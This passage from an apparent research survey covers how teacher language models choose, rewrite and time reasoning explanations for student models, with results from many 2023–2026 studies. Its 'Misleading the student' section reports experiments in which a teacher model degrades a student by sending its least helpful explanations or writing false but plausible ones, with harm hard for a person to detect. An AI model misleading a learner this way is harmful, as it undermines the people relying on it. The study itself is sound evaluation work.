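The opposite problem is a token so unfamiliar that its rank runs into the thousands. The student can hardly distinguish rank 5,000 from rank 50,000, so they count any rank above 100 as 100. The result is the rank-surprisal ratio:

RSR = Σ min(rₖ, 100) / Σ sₖ

A lower ratio is better. Here are three traces of three tokens each:

| Trace | Ranks | Surprisals | RSR |
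|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected but close | 1, 4, 2 | 0.2, 2.5, 1.3 | 7/4 = 1.75 |
| Far from the student | 3, 20, 9 | 1.5, 5, 3.5 | 32/10 = 3.2 |
| What the student would write | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 3/0.4 = 7.5 |

Choosing by probability alone would pick the last trace, which has a total surprisal of only 0.4. Ranking by the ratio puts that trace at the bottom, because the student has almost nothing to learn from it.

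For each student, Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 teachers by the ratio of their traces and compared this ranking with the order of the student's scores after training. The average correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean the two orders always matched. It was 0.49 for average surprisal alone and 0.59 for average rank alone. A score based on word frequencies, which doesn't depend on the student, reached 0.65, another sign that some traces are better than others for students in general.

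They also used the ratio to choose one trace for each problem from 33 candidates, three from each of 11 teachers. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 53.2 after training on these traces, compared with 46.4 when they chose the most probable traces and 45.7 when they chose at random. Most of this gain comes from avoiding unsuitable teachers. The best single teacher would have given 52.0, but finding that teacher by trial would have meant training 11 students.

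Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio has no theoretical derivation, and its cap on ranks has to be chosen carefully. The correlation fell only to 0.82 with a cap of 500, but it fell to 0.70 with a cap of 50, which is no better than with no cap. Nearly all the evidence comes from one collection of mathematics traces, so a developer working on code or law would have to test the ratio again.

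### How much the gap matters in practice

In April 2026 Kajitsuka and colleagues re-examined what they call the capacity gap, the tendency of distillation to do worse when the teacher is far more capable than the student. They accept that the gap exists, but they object to the advice developers might draw from it, to search through weaker teachers even when a much stronger one is available.

One criticism of Li and colleagues' comparison is that mathematics scores dropped after fine-tuning on their own data, so they were largely comparing degrees of harm. Another is that, for each pair of teachers, they kept only the problems that both had solved. This isolates the quality of the rationales but discards the stronger teacher's solutions to problems that only it could solve. Some of the students were also larger than their teachers, which makes little sense for a developer who wants a cheap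 model.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran their own comparison on the 15 reasoning tasks where distillation had looked most promising. Every student was smaller than its teachers, and each teacher contributed all the problems it had solved. They looked for tasks where the weaker teacher produced the better student at the smallest sizes, but its advantage shrank or reversed as students grew. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, this pattern appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks on which distillation reliably helped. With teachers that differed in reasoning length, it appeared in only 2 of 10.

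Eight out of eleven is too many to call an exception, so the gap between large and small teachers holds up better in this test than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. The result for long reasoning is a more serious challenge to Li and colleagues. But most of the tests had only about 100 questions and one training run per student, so the result on any single task is uncertain.

The practical advice rests mainly on two tasks, matching brackets and sorting words, where the teachers differed greatly in ability. On these tasks, the stronger teacher's students did as well or better at every size. Most of that advantage disappeared when Kajitsuka and colleagues gave both teachers' students the same amount of data. The stronger teacher had supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and the extra data seems to have mattered more than the quality of its explanations.

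This helps reconcile the two sets of findings, because a small student may learn more from a weaker teacher's solution to a given problem, while the stronger teacher can still be the better choice because it solves more problems. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, every teacher supplied 5,000 traces, so a strong teacher couldn't provide more data, and the best-known case of a weaker teacher producing a better student involved teachers only four points apart. Kajitsuka and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity gap may matter more when the candidate teachers are about equally good.

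### Choosing and rewriting rationales for a student

The simplest remedy is to mix long and short reasoning in the training data. When Li and colleagues combined one part long reasoning with four parts short, their 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 when trained on short reasoning alone. Other methods try to match individual rationales to the student.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, test whether a rationale helps the student reach the correct answer before any training. They use perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

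rationale difficulty = perplexity of the answer given question and rationale / perplexity of the answer given the question alone

Suppose the answer to the cafeteria problem is the single token "9", and the student gives it a probability of 0.1 from the question alone and 0.5 after reading the rationale. The perplexity falls from 10 to 2, so the difficulty is 2/10, or 0.2. Yan and colleagues control the share of wrong rationales, remove near-duplicates, and then keep the three rationales with the lowest difficulty for each question. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.6% over ordinary distillation for small Flan-T5 students, which were already old by 2025.

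The formula is vulnerable to leakage, because a rationale that simply states the answer would get an excellent score without explaining anything. It also may not work as well on long traces. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used it to choose among three DeepSeek-R1 traces for each problem. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters scored about a point higher than with randomly chosen traces, while Qwen2.5-7B scored about a point lower.

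A developer can also restrict how the teacher writes rationales, instead of choosing among finished ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, had GPT-5.1 solve a small sample of the questions and grouped its strategies into a bank of short outlines, such as "compute the unit rate, then combine quantities". For each new question, the program retrieves the outlines that seem most relevant, and the teacher follows one of them. The idea is that a student learns more easily from a few recurring strategies than from a new one each time. Qwen 3 1.7B scored 59.7% on MATH after this training, compared with 49.2% after training on GPT-5.1's ordinary chains of thought.

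The outlines probably didn't cause that gain. With the same prompt and output format but empty outlines, the student scored 60.1%, and with randomly chosen outlines it scored 60.0%. The teacher's rationales had become much less uniform, yet the student did just as well. The format in which the teacher had to write may have produced most of the gain on MATH. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the outlines did seem to help, with the student scoring 74.8% against 72.2% for empty ones.

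Lan and colleagues adjust the teacher's style by averaging the weights of a model that reasons at length and one that answers briefly, the technique Kim and colleagues used to study hesitation words:

mixed teacher = λ × brief model + (1 − λ) × reasoning model

Teachers with intermediate values of λ usually produced better students than either original model. No single value was best on every test, so Lan and colleagues generated solutions with five values and selected one per problem. Their selection score, like the rank-surprisal ratio, favours traces whose surprising tokens still rank high among the student's predictions. Trained on the selected solutions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 40.2 on seven tests, compared with 37.8 for brief solutions, 32.3 for long ones and 39.1 for the best mixture of existing teachers. The gain over that mixture is small, and the method needs two teachers whose weights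 the developer can average.

A model trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems often starts on one approach, abandons it and tries another. This may help it find the answer, but a student trained on its reasoning traces also learns to write out the failed attempts. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to remove these attempts and restate the rest, using rewards computed partly from the student's own probabilities. They rewrote only the 8,819 of 30,000 traces that contained failed steps, and left the final answers unchanged.

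After training on the rewritten traces, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.2 on mathematics, against 51.8 with the original traces. On general knowledge and science questions, it scored 71.1, against 56.3 with the original traces. The student had scored 70.0 on these questions before any training, so most of the difference came from avoiding the damage that the original traces did. Luo and colleagues avoided it almost as well with a much simpler change, replacing the same 8,819 traces with solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the student. The student then scored 70.5 on these questions but only 51.5 on mathematics, so the rewriting seems to have preserved something useful from R1 that the smaller model couldn't supply.

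Two methods from October 2026 go further towards the student's own way of writing by using much less of the teacher's prose. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the student writes the first draft and the teacher revises it, keeping the sound reasoning and removing what the evidence doesn't support. If the draft's answer is wrong, the teacher gets the correct one to work towards. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps the strong teacher's answer but has another model write the reasoning in the style of the student's model family.

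### Weak teachers and strong students

A student may learn even from a teacher that is no better than it is at the task. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters as the teacher. Reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length, but it solved only 59.0% of the problems in a MATH test, while the student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 60.2%. After training on the teacher's correct solutions, the student solved 79.0%. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the student gave a slightly higher score, 80.2%, but took about 25 times as long.

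The student can't have got all of that ability from a teacher that solved 59% of the problems. It more likely knew the mathematics already and learned to apply it in longer, more careful solutions. In one example, the teacher set up a problem correctly but made a numerical error. The trained student used the same structure and got the arithmetic right. Its solution was 984 tokens long. Before training, it had written 307 tokens and got the wrong answer.

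Yuan and colleagues tested this by comparing teachers that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with teachers that hadn't. When solutions weren't filtered for correct answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with this training brought the student to 71.2%, while a 32-billion-parameter teacher without it brought the student to only 67.2%. Even solutions that all ended in wrong answers raised the student's average over five tests from 30.7% to 43.8%, though correct solutions raised it to 50.8%. This resembles the results with false traces, where much of the gain came from the form of the reasoning.

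A teacher can be too weak. When Yuan and colleagues used all the solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter reasoner that solved 32.2% of the MATH test, the student's score fell from 60.2% to 52.0%. When they kept only the correct solutions, the score rose to 69.2%. Strengthening the teacher also soon stopped making much difference. For a 32-billion-parameter student, going from a 1.5- to a 7-billion-parameter teacher improved the MATH score by 11.4%, and going on to 32 billion added only 0.4%.

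A weak model can also guide a strong one without changing the strong model's weights. During training in Liang, Wang and colleagues' *Allspark* (2026), a small teacher and a frozen copy of itself take turns writing segments of a chain of thought, and the copy gives the final answer. A stronger model then replaces the copy, and the teacher's segments steer its reasoning on each new problem. Because the models exchange only text, the stronger one can come from a different family and use a different tokenizer.

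## Deciding which problems to explain

A teacher that helps a student during its work has to choose which problems to explain, because each explanation uses resources and some explanations lead the student to change a right answer to a wrong one. Saha and colleagues studied this choice by limiting how many problems the teacher could explain. A teacher that had the correct answers could choose far better than chance by predicting how the student would respond to each explanation. When a weak teacher had to rely on its own answers, most of that advantage disappeared.

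### A limited number of explanations

Saha and colleagues set the intervention budget, the share of test problems that the teacher may explain, at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. When the teacher explained a problem, its explanation replaced the student's chain of thought. Both models had four to eight solved examples in their prompts, and neither model's weights changed.

The problems came from StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that depend on several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The models, which are now old, were Google's Flan-T5-Large and the larger Flan-T5-XL, and Meta's LLaMA with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters.

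The first-step hints on GSM8K left the student some work to do. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The hint would be that she sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May, and the student would still have to add the two months. On the other datasets, the teacher gave its whole explanation without the final answer, but this can still come close to giving the answer away. One sample explanation for CommonsenseQA, about what a person might see at the scene of a brutal killing, confirms one option, a bloody mess, and rules out the other four.

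### Explaining problems at random

Saha and colleagues first let the teacher explain randomly chosen problems. The table shows the percentage of problems the student answered correctly without help and with an explanation for every problem, either from the teacher or from the people who wrote explanations for the datasets.

| Questions | Student | Model teacher | No help | Model explanations | Human explanations |
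|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 58.5 | 63.0 | 82.0 |
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-Large | 68.1 | 61.9 | 87.8 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | 61.1 | 69.4 | 81.2 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-7B | 77.6 | 69.1 | 92.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 84.8 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-Large | 92.4 | 85.2 | 92.2 |
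| GSM8K | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | 9.6 | 12.3 | 21.1 |
| GSM8K | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-7B | 16.5 | 14.3 | 26.9 |

Larger teachers helped smaller students, and smaller teachers made larger students worse. Human explanations were better than the models' in every comparison, though this is a little unfair to the models because the human explanations support the correct answer, while a model's may lead to a wrong one.

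On StrategyQA, explanations from the larger teachers closed only about half of the gap between teacher and student. LLaMA-65B scored 16.5 points higher than LLaMA-7B when each worked alone, and its explanations raised LLaMA-7B's score by 8.3 points. Someone who only wanted correct answers would do better to let the larger model answer, since it has already written out the reasoning and needs only a few more tokens to finish. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether explanations help than as a way to save money.

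### Predicting how much an explanation will help

A teacher that picks problems at random will explain some that the student could already solve and others that it will get wrong anyway. Saha and colleagues' alternative is for the teacher to estimate the probability that the student would give to the correct answer, once with the student's own reasoning and once with the teacher's explanation. The teacher then explains the problems with the largest difference:

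expected utility = estimated probability with help − estimated probability without help

The teacher makes these estimates by imitating the student, after seeing its work on a few problems. For the estimate without help, the teacher's prompt contains the student's reasoning and answers on those problems, with an instruction to simulate an AI model's answer. In one example, the question is whether Albany, Georgia, will reach 100,000 inhabitants before Albany, New York. The student confused the New York Albany with something larger and put the population of "New York" at 365,040. To predict this student well, the teacher has to expect such mistakes.

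For the estimate with help, the examples show what the student answered after reading the teacher's explanations. The new problem already includes the teacher's explanation, so the teacher only completes the answer. In both cases, a program reads the probability the teacher gives to the correct answer while imitating the student.

Suppose the teacher has three problems and can explain only one:

| Problem | Without help | With help | Difference |
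|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Two-step word problem | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Calculus problem | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The largest difference is for the word problem. A teacher that chose the problem with the lowest probability without help would explain the calculus problem, which the student would probably still get wrong. One that chose the problem with the highest probability with help would explain the addition, which the student would probably have got right anyway. If these probabilities are exact, the student will get an average of 1.4 of the three problems right without help. Explaining the word problem raises that average to 1.9, while explaining either of the others raises it only to 1.45.

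Expected utility is an imperfect guide to which problems to explain, because the students in the experiment always gave their most probable answer. On a yes-or-no question, an explanation that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.55 to 0.95 doesn't change the student's answer, which was already correct. One that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 corrects a mistake but has a much lower expected utility.

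The method also saves less work than readers might expect from the word "budget". Before the teacher can rank the problems and choose which explanations to send, it must have all the problems, write an explanation for each one and imitate the student twice on each. Saha and colleagues measure the budget by the number of explanations sent, regardless of their length.

### Results when the teacher has the correct answers

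These are Flan-T5-Large's scores on StrategyQA with Flan-T5-XL as its teacher. With no help, the student scored 58.5%.

| How the teacher chose problems | 20% budget | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Teacher most confident | 58.7 | 60.1 | 57.4 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Lowest estimate without help | 64.2 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Highest estimate with help | 64.8 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 63.0 |
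| Expected utility | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| True utility | 76.6 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

At a 20% budget, choosing problems by expected utility scored 7 points higher than choosing at random and 9 points higher than the student without explanations. The score peaked at 71.3% with a 40% budget. It fell from 69.9% to 63.0% as the budget rose from 80% to 100%, because the last problems added had the lowest expected utility and explaining them mostly did harm. This teacher would therefore do better to withhold some explanations even with no limit on its budget.

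True utility replaces the teacher's estimates with the student's actual probabilities, which shows how well the method could work if the teacher predicted the student perfectly. At a 20% budget, perfect prediction would add almost another 9 points. True utility isn't practical, because the student would have to read every explanation before the teacher could decide which ones to send.

Expected utility also beat random choice on the other collections, though by less. At a 20% budget, LLaMA-7B solved 13.7% of GSM8K with help from LLaMA-13B, compared with 10.2% for random choice, and Flan-T5-Large scored 87.3% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 85.8%. On CommonsenseQA with larger budgets, using only the estimate with help worked slightly better than using the difference.

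With good selection, even a weaker model could help a stronger one. Flan-T5-Large lowered Flan-T5-XL's StrategyQA score from 68.1% to 61.9% when it explained every problem, but raised it to 72.6% when it explained only the best 60%. Saha and colleagues also tried tailoring the wording of explanations to the student, but this helped less than choosing the problems well.

### Results when the teacher has to trust its own answers

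Besides measuring the student's progress, the correct answers in this method filter out many of the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher's explanation leads to a wrong answer, the estimated probability that the student answers correctly with help is usually low, and the problem drops down the ranking.

A teacher without an answer key has to treat its own answers as correct, which removed most of the benefit for Flan-T5-XL. At a 20% budget, choosing problems by the difference between the estimates with and without help gave a student score of 62.3%, about 2 points better than random choice. Choosing the problems with the lowest estimate without help gave 62.6%. Given the variation between runs, these results provide no evidence that the difference is a better guide than the simpler estimate when the teacher is often wrong.

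LLaMA-65B did better because more of its answers were correct. With a 20% budget and no answer key, it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 61.1% to 66.2%, almost the same as with the key (66.5%) and about 4 points above choosing problems at random. The key mattered more at larger budgets. At 80%, the student scored 72.8% with the key and 70.6% without it, compared with 69.4% when the teacher explained every problem. Without the key, the teacher was much worse at identifying which explanations to withhold. Saha and colleagues did not report the simpler rankings for this pair of models, so it is unclear whether a strong teacher needs both estimates.

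### Newer models as tutors

There appears to be no published test of this ranking on current models. The closest successor, Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026), in *DICE*, uses the same subtraction to decide whether a tutor should interrupt a student in conversation:

intervention value = expected progress with the tutor's help − expected progress without it

Pal and colleagues run a simulated student several times with a given kind of help and several times without it, instead of asking the tutor to guess the student's response. A stronger model then scores each continuation as 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress or 0 for none. When they applied this method to existing tutoring data, nearly half of the recommended interventions had no benefit or did harm. They attribute this to the annotators being able to see the solution, which makes correcting the student always look reasonable, while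 a tutor in use sees only the student's words.

Pal and colleagues then trained a tutor on these examples, giving more weight to interventions with higher value. The trained tutor doesn't need to rank a whole set of problems. One version subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of every action except letting the student continue, so it steps in only when the score for helping is high enough to outweigh the penalty. In sessions of three increasingly hard problems, its student solved all three 56.4% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the best existing method. It interrupted students who were already right in 2.8% of sessions, compared with at least 42% for the other methods.

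This version made the opposite mistake, accepting wrong responses, more often. It did so at a rate of 0.39 in a test on single problems, and in the longer sessions it needed a separate checking step to avoid accepting wrong final answers. The tutor and student were both Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so this is not evidence about current models either.

More recent models seem to help too readily when they can't see how an attempt will end. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 watch a Qwen2.5-7B student work on mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teachers saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once per problem. They did so on 90% of problems, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems the student had solved by itself.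 Telling the teachers to step in only if truly necessary made little difference.

When the teachers instead saw the student's whole attempt and whether its answer was right, they intervened on 54% of problems. They almost never corrected a right answer, and they must have intervened on roughly nine in ten of the wrong ones. They became selective mainly because they were told which answers were wrong.

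In the first condition, 25.5% of interruptions corrected a wrong answer and 5.4% turned a right answer wrong, a net gain of 20 points. When teachers had the full attempt and the verdict, the net gain per intervention was 30 points. Multiplying these gains by how often the teachers stepped in gives about 18 and 16 points, respectively, over all the problems. Frequent interruption was therefore a reasonable way to raise the student's score in a test that didn't penalize interruptions. It becomes wasteful when interruptions are penalized, or when the aim is for the student to do the reasoning.

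Some of the gain probably came from interruptions that gave away the solution. On 30 brain teasers, the models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their interruptions, compared with 5.4% for human participants, who also interrupted less often and much later. On the debugging problems, the student gained more when it had to answer immediately after the interruption than when it could keep reasoning. Teo and colleagues suggest this is because the message often contained the solution or made it obvious.

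Language models can make the underlying calculation in a simpler setting. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, used a network of points with a reward at each one. A learner knows only some of the connections and takes the most rewarding path it can find. The teacher sees that path and may reveal one connection. The ideal choice has the same form as expected utility. For each set of connections K that the learner might know, it multiplies the probability of K by the improvement from learning connection x:

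utility of x = Σ P(K | path) × [best reward knowing K and x − best reward knowing K]

This formula fitted the choices of most models better than rules such as revealing the connection with the highest rewards. But the teacher had a complete map and had to reveal something every time. A tutor reading an unfinished solution has to judge what the student knows from much less information, and it can also choose to say nothing.

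### Using only half of the comparison

Many systems estimate only how likely the small model is to solve a problem without help, which is easier than predicting the effect of an explanation. In a cascade, which *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (2025) describes as the usual design, a small model tries the problem first and a large one takes over if the small model's confidence is too low. One measure of confidence is how often repeated attempts agree. This design assumes that the large model will do better. In the example above, it would hand over the calculus problem first. That is sensible if the large model can do calculus, because the small model no longer has to understand an explanation.

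Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, instead estimate how likely the teacher is to solve a task. Their student, Qwen2.5-3B, carries out tasks on web pages, and when it fails it can train on a successful attempt by GPT-4o. But GPT-4o completed only 84 of the 125 tasks in one test, so calling it after every failure wastes money. A program finds similar past failures and calculates how often the teacher solved them, giving the closest matches the most weight. If the rate is too low, the program doesn't call GPT-4o. With one training method, this cut the calls on that test from 87 to 70.5 on average without reducing the student's success. With another, it cut them from 76.5 to 55.5, but the student completed 42 tasks instead of 44.5.

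A developer faces the same choice when selecting problems for a training set. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read a student's poor solutions and list the missing skills, then select training problems that needed those skills. A separate model scores each step to find the poor solutions, so this stage doesn't need an answer key. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 44.0% to 51.5% on MATH after this training, compared with 44.8% after training on the ordinary problems and 46.0% after training on problems that merely resembled the ones it had failed. The missing skills were often basic, such as simple algebra, and a search for similar-looking problems can overlook them.

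The assumption that every explanation uses the same number of tokens also matters in training. *PIVOT* (2026) divided a budget of 8,000 teacher tokens among two, four or eight of a student's attempts. Two long interventions worked better than eight short ones, perhaps because the short ones ended before the teacher had finished a line of reasoning. If the budget counted only the number of interventions, the two long ones would use a quarter as much of it as the eight short ones, even though both sets were allotted 8,000 tokens.

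### Letting the student ask for help

The student can also decide which problems need explaining. It has direct access to its own work, so the teacher wouldn't need to imitate it. Without training, though, small models do this badly. In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) let small models send one question to a stronger adviser while solving mathematics and programming problems. The models did not reliably ask more often on harder problems, and often asked less. Asking frequently lowered their accuracy. Many questions left out information the adviser needed, and the adviser could see only the question.

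Kim, Li and Lee then trained a Qwen2.5-7B student to ask for advice when it needed it. They had the student try each training problem 16 times alone, and marked the problem as one to ask about if it succeeded 12 times or fewer. They again left out how much the advice would help, this time deliberately, because the value of advice depends on the question and the student had not yet learned to write good questions. Later stages of training taught a second model to write the questions and the student to use the replies. The trained system got better results for its cost than handing over whole problems or switching models partway through.

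Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a commercial product in which a smaller Claude model works through a task and decides when to consult a larger one, with an optional limit on the number of consultations. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Haiku's score rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with Opus as its adviser. The larger Sonnet gained 2.7 points on a set of programming tasks. These results show that advice helps, but they don't show that the models chose good moments to ask for it, because there was no comparison with a version that asked at random moments.

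Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation suggests that there is room for improvement in when models ask for advice. A short reminder to consult the adviser raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's, and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where the model would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The model tended to ask immediately, before it had gathered enough information for the advice to be useful.

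Models also respond poorly to the price of help. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions worth one point each. A model could answer by itself or pay for an expert's answer, so asking was worthwhile only if

expert's accuracy − cost of asking > model's probability of being right alone

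When the penalty for asking the expert was highest, a correct answer from the expert scored −0.5 points, while a wrong answer without help scored 0. The models still asked between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time. They asked more when they were less confident. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by at least 42 percentage points, but the largest increase was 5.6 points and some models asked less.

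A program that applied the formula for the models earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question on a separate set of questions. It did just as well or slightly better when You and colleagues replaced the model's confidence on each question with its average accuracy. In this test, nearly all of the gain came from accounting for the expert's accuracy and the price, and none came from identifying the questions on which the model most needed help.

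## Fitting the explanation to what the student does not know

After a teacher picks a problem to explain, it has to decide what to write. In 2023, Saha and colleagues had a teacher imitate explanations that had already helped the student, which raised the student's score only slightly. In a November 2026 experiment, the benefit was larger when the teacher first tested why the student was failing and then chose what to teach it.

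### Imitating explanations that worked

In the experiments on choosing problems, the teacher wrote each explanation as it would for itself. To tailor the explanations, Saha and colleagues collected StrategyQA questions that the student got wrong with its own reasoning but right after reading a human explanation. The teacher's prompt contained a few of these questions, each with its answer, the student's failed reasoning and the human explanation that corrected it. The teacher then explained new questions the same way. For comparison, an ordinary teacher imitated human explanations picked at random. Both teachers used expected utility to choose which problems to explain.

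The table shows the student's scores. Flan-T5-XL taught Flan-T5-Large, and LLaMA-65B taught LLaMA-7B.

| Student | Explanations | 20% budget | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | Ordinary | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Flan-T5-Large | Tailored | 69.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 62.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | Ordinary | 66.5 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | Tailored | 69.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 69.6 |

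The largest difference is 2.4 points, for LLaMA-7B at a 20% budget. Its p-value is 0.09, so a difference this large would turn up about 9% of the time even if tailoring did nothing. For Flan-T5-Large, tailoring added about 1.5 points at a 20% budget and raised the peak score from 71.3% to 72.6%, but tailored explanations did slightly worse than ordinary ones at the two largest budgets.

With human explanations of the same problems, Flan-T5-Large reached 81.5% at a 60% budget. These explanations always supported the correct answer but were not written for a language model. When a teacher was often wrong, getting the facts right could help much more than adjusting to the student.

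Saha and colleagues note that tailored explanations were generally shorter, simpler and more directly related to the question. In one example, the question was whether Narcan would have prevented the death of the singer Amy Winehouse. The two facts that matter are that Narcan reverses opioid overdoses and that Winehouse died of alcohol poisoning. The ordinary explanation included both, along with her nationality, the year she died and the drug's generic name, and the student model, LLaMA-7B, answered incorrectly. The student answered correctly when given the tailored explanation, which contained only the two relevant facts.

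Some tailored explanations also came closer to leaking the answer. When the question was whether someone could program a computer entirely in Boolean algebra, the tailored explanation added that programmers use Boolean algebra. Another question was whether Planned Parenthood, which runs health clinics, could tell a patient's university about a herpes infection. The tailored explanation included the claim that the organisation had no access to the patient's medical records, which is odd for a clinic but led the student to the right answer.

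Saha and colleagues compared tailored explanations only with ones modelled on random human explanations. Short, pointed explanations might help any weak model, so these results don't show that the teacher fitted its explanations to LLaMA-7B in particular. A better control would be explanations modelled on another student's corrected mistakes.

Tailored wording hasn't helped human learners much either. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, one group read a general explanation. A second group also read a description of their own mistake, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, but did no better on the final test. A third group discussed each problem with Gemini, which asked questions to guide them to the right equation. This group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the first two on problems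 like those they had practised, though their sessions took nearly twice as long.

### Carrying the lesson over to new problems

So far the teacher had explained the very problems on which researchers scored the student. When Saha and colleagues instead used explained problems as worked examples, LLaMA-65B explained two per round for five rounds, and these replaced the usual human-written examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt. These are the student's scores on other StrategyQA questions:

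| Examples in the prompt | 2 examples | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 55.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| With the student's explanations | 56.1 | 55.3 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| With the teacher's explanations | 55.7 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 61.6 |

With the teacher's explanations, the score rose by about 6 points, mostly in the second round. The final score was 2.6 points above the best result without explanations. However, LLaMA-7B had scored 61.1% in the earlier experiments with human-written examples in its prompt and no teacher. The teacher's ten examples therefore didn't improve on the human ones they replaced, but they were about as good, which is useful for a task where nobody has written examples.

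The student did worse as it saw more of its own explanations. Saha and colleagues suggest it was overfitting to poor reasoning. The choice of problems may have contributed, because expected utility favours problems the student would probably get wrong without help. If the student explained the same problems as the teacher, its prompt would have contained many wrong answers as well as bad explanations.

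### Misleading the student

Saha and colleagues also tested whether a teacher could make its student worse. They first reversed the ranking, so that the teacher explained the problems with the lowest expected utility. The student, Flan-T5-Large, scored 58.5% without help. Its score fell to 53.0% when the teacher explained 20% of the problems, and to 50.8% when the teacher explained 60%, which is about chance for yes-or-no questions.

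When the teacher explained every problem, the student scored 62.5%, higher than with no help. This full set included the harmful explanations, and the teacher's prompt hadn't asked for anything misleading. The harm came from sending the bad explanations and holding back the good ones. A person who inspected the harmful explanations might find mistakes but no sign of an attempt to deceive.

In a second test, the researchers made small changes to human explanations to make them false but plausible. For a question about whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, they changed the explanation so that strawberries grow high up on a tree instead of close to the ground. They showed the teacher several of these false explanations with wrong answers, and it wrote explanations for new questions in the same style.

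When the teacher explained 20% to 80% of the problems, deliberately false explanations lowered the student's score by 1 to 3 points compared with ordinary ones. The student still scored at least 8 points higher than without help. When the teacher explained every problem, the two kinds of explanation gave almost the same score, 62.7% and 63.0%, so Flan-T5-XL seems to have been poor at writing false explanations on request. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about current models, which could probably write much more convincing ones.

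The student also had no real chance to reject bad help, because the teacher's explanation replaced its own reasoning. A developer could instead let the student reason first and then choose between its own argument and the teacher's, but a student that could reliably recognise the better argument would need less help. It may be safer to test the help on problems with known answers before the student relies on it.

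### Working out what a learner knows

A teacher can imitate explanations that once worked without considering what its student knows, but human teachers often do consider this. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to infer what someone knows or believes from their behaviour, and to use this to predict what they will do. In the network task that Harootonian and colleagues gave to language models, the teacher sees a learner's path and reveals one connection. To teach well, it has to infer from the path what the learner knows.

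Here is a simplified version of an example from the task's instructions. From the start, a learner can go to A (worth 2 points) or B (1 point). From A or B it can go to C (0) or D (1), and from C or D it can go to E (3) or F (1). The best route is A, D, E, which earns 6 points, but the learner takes A, D, F and earns 4.

The teacher can assume that the learner took the best route it knew. The learner would have used the connection from D to E if it had known about it, so it must not know that connection. Revealing it is certain to raise the learner's score by 2 points.

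The route A, C, E earns 5 points, so the learner must also lack A–C, C–E or both. Revealing C–E would gain a point if the learner knows A–C but not C–E, and nothing otherwise. If the three possibilities are equally likely, the expected gain is a third of a point. The ideal teacher therefore reveals D–E. Researchers call this kind of reasoning, from a choice back to the knowledge behind it, inverse planning.

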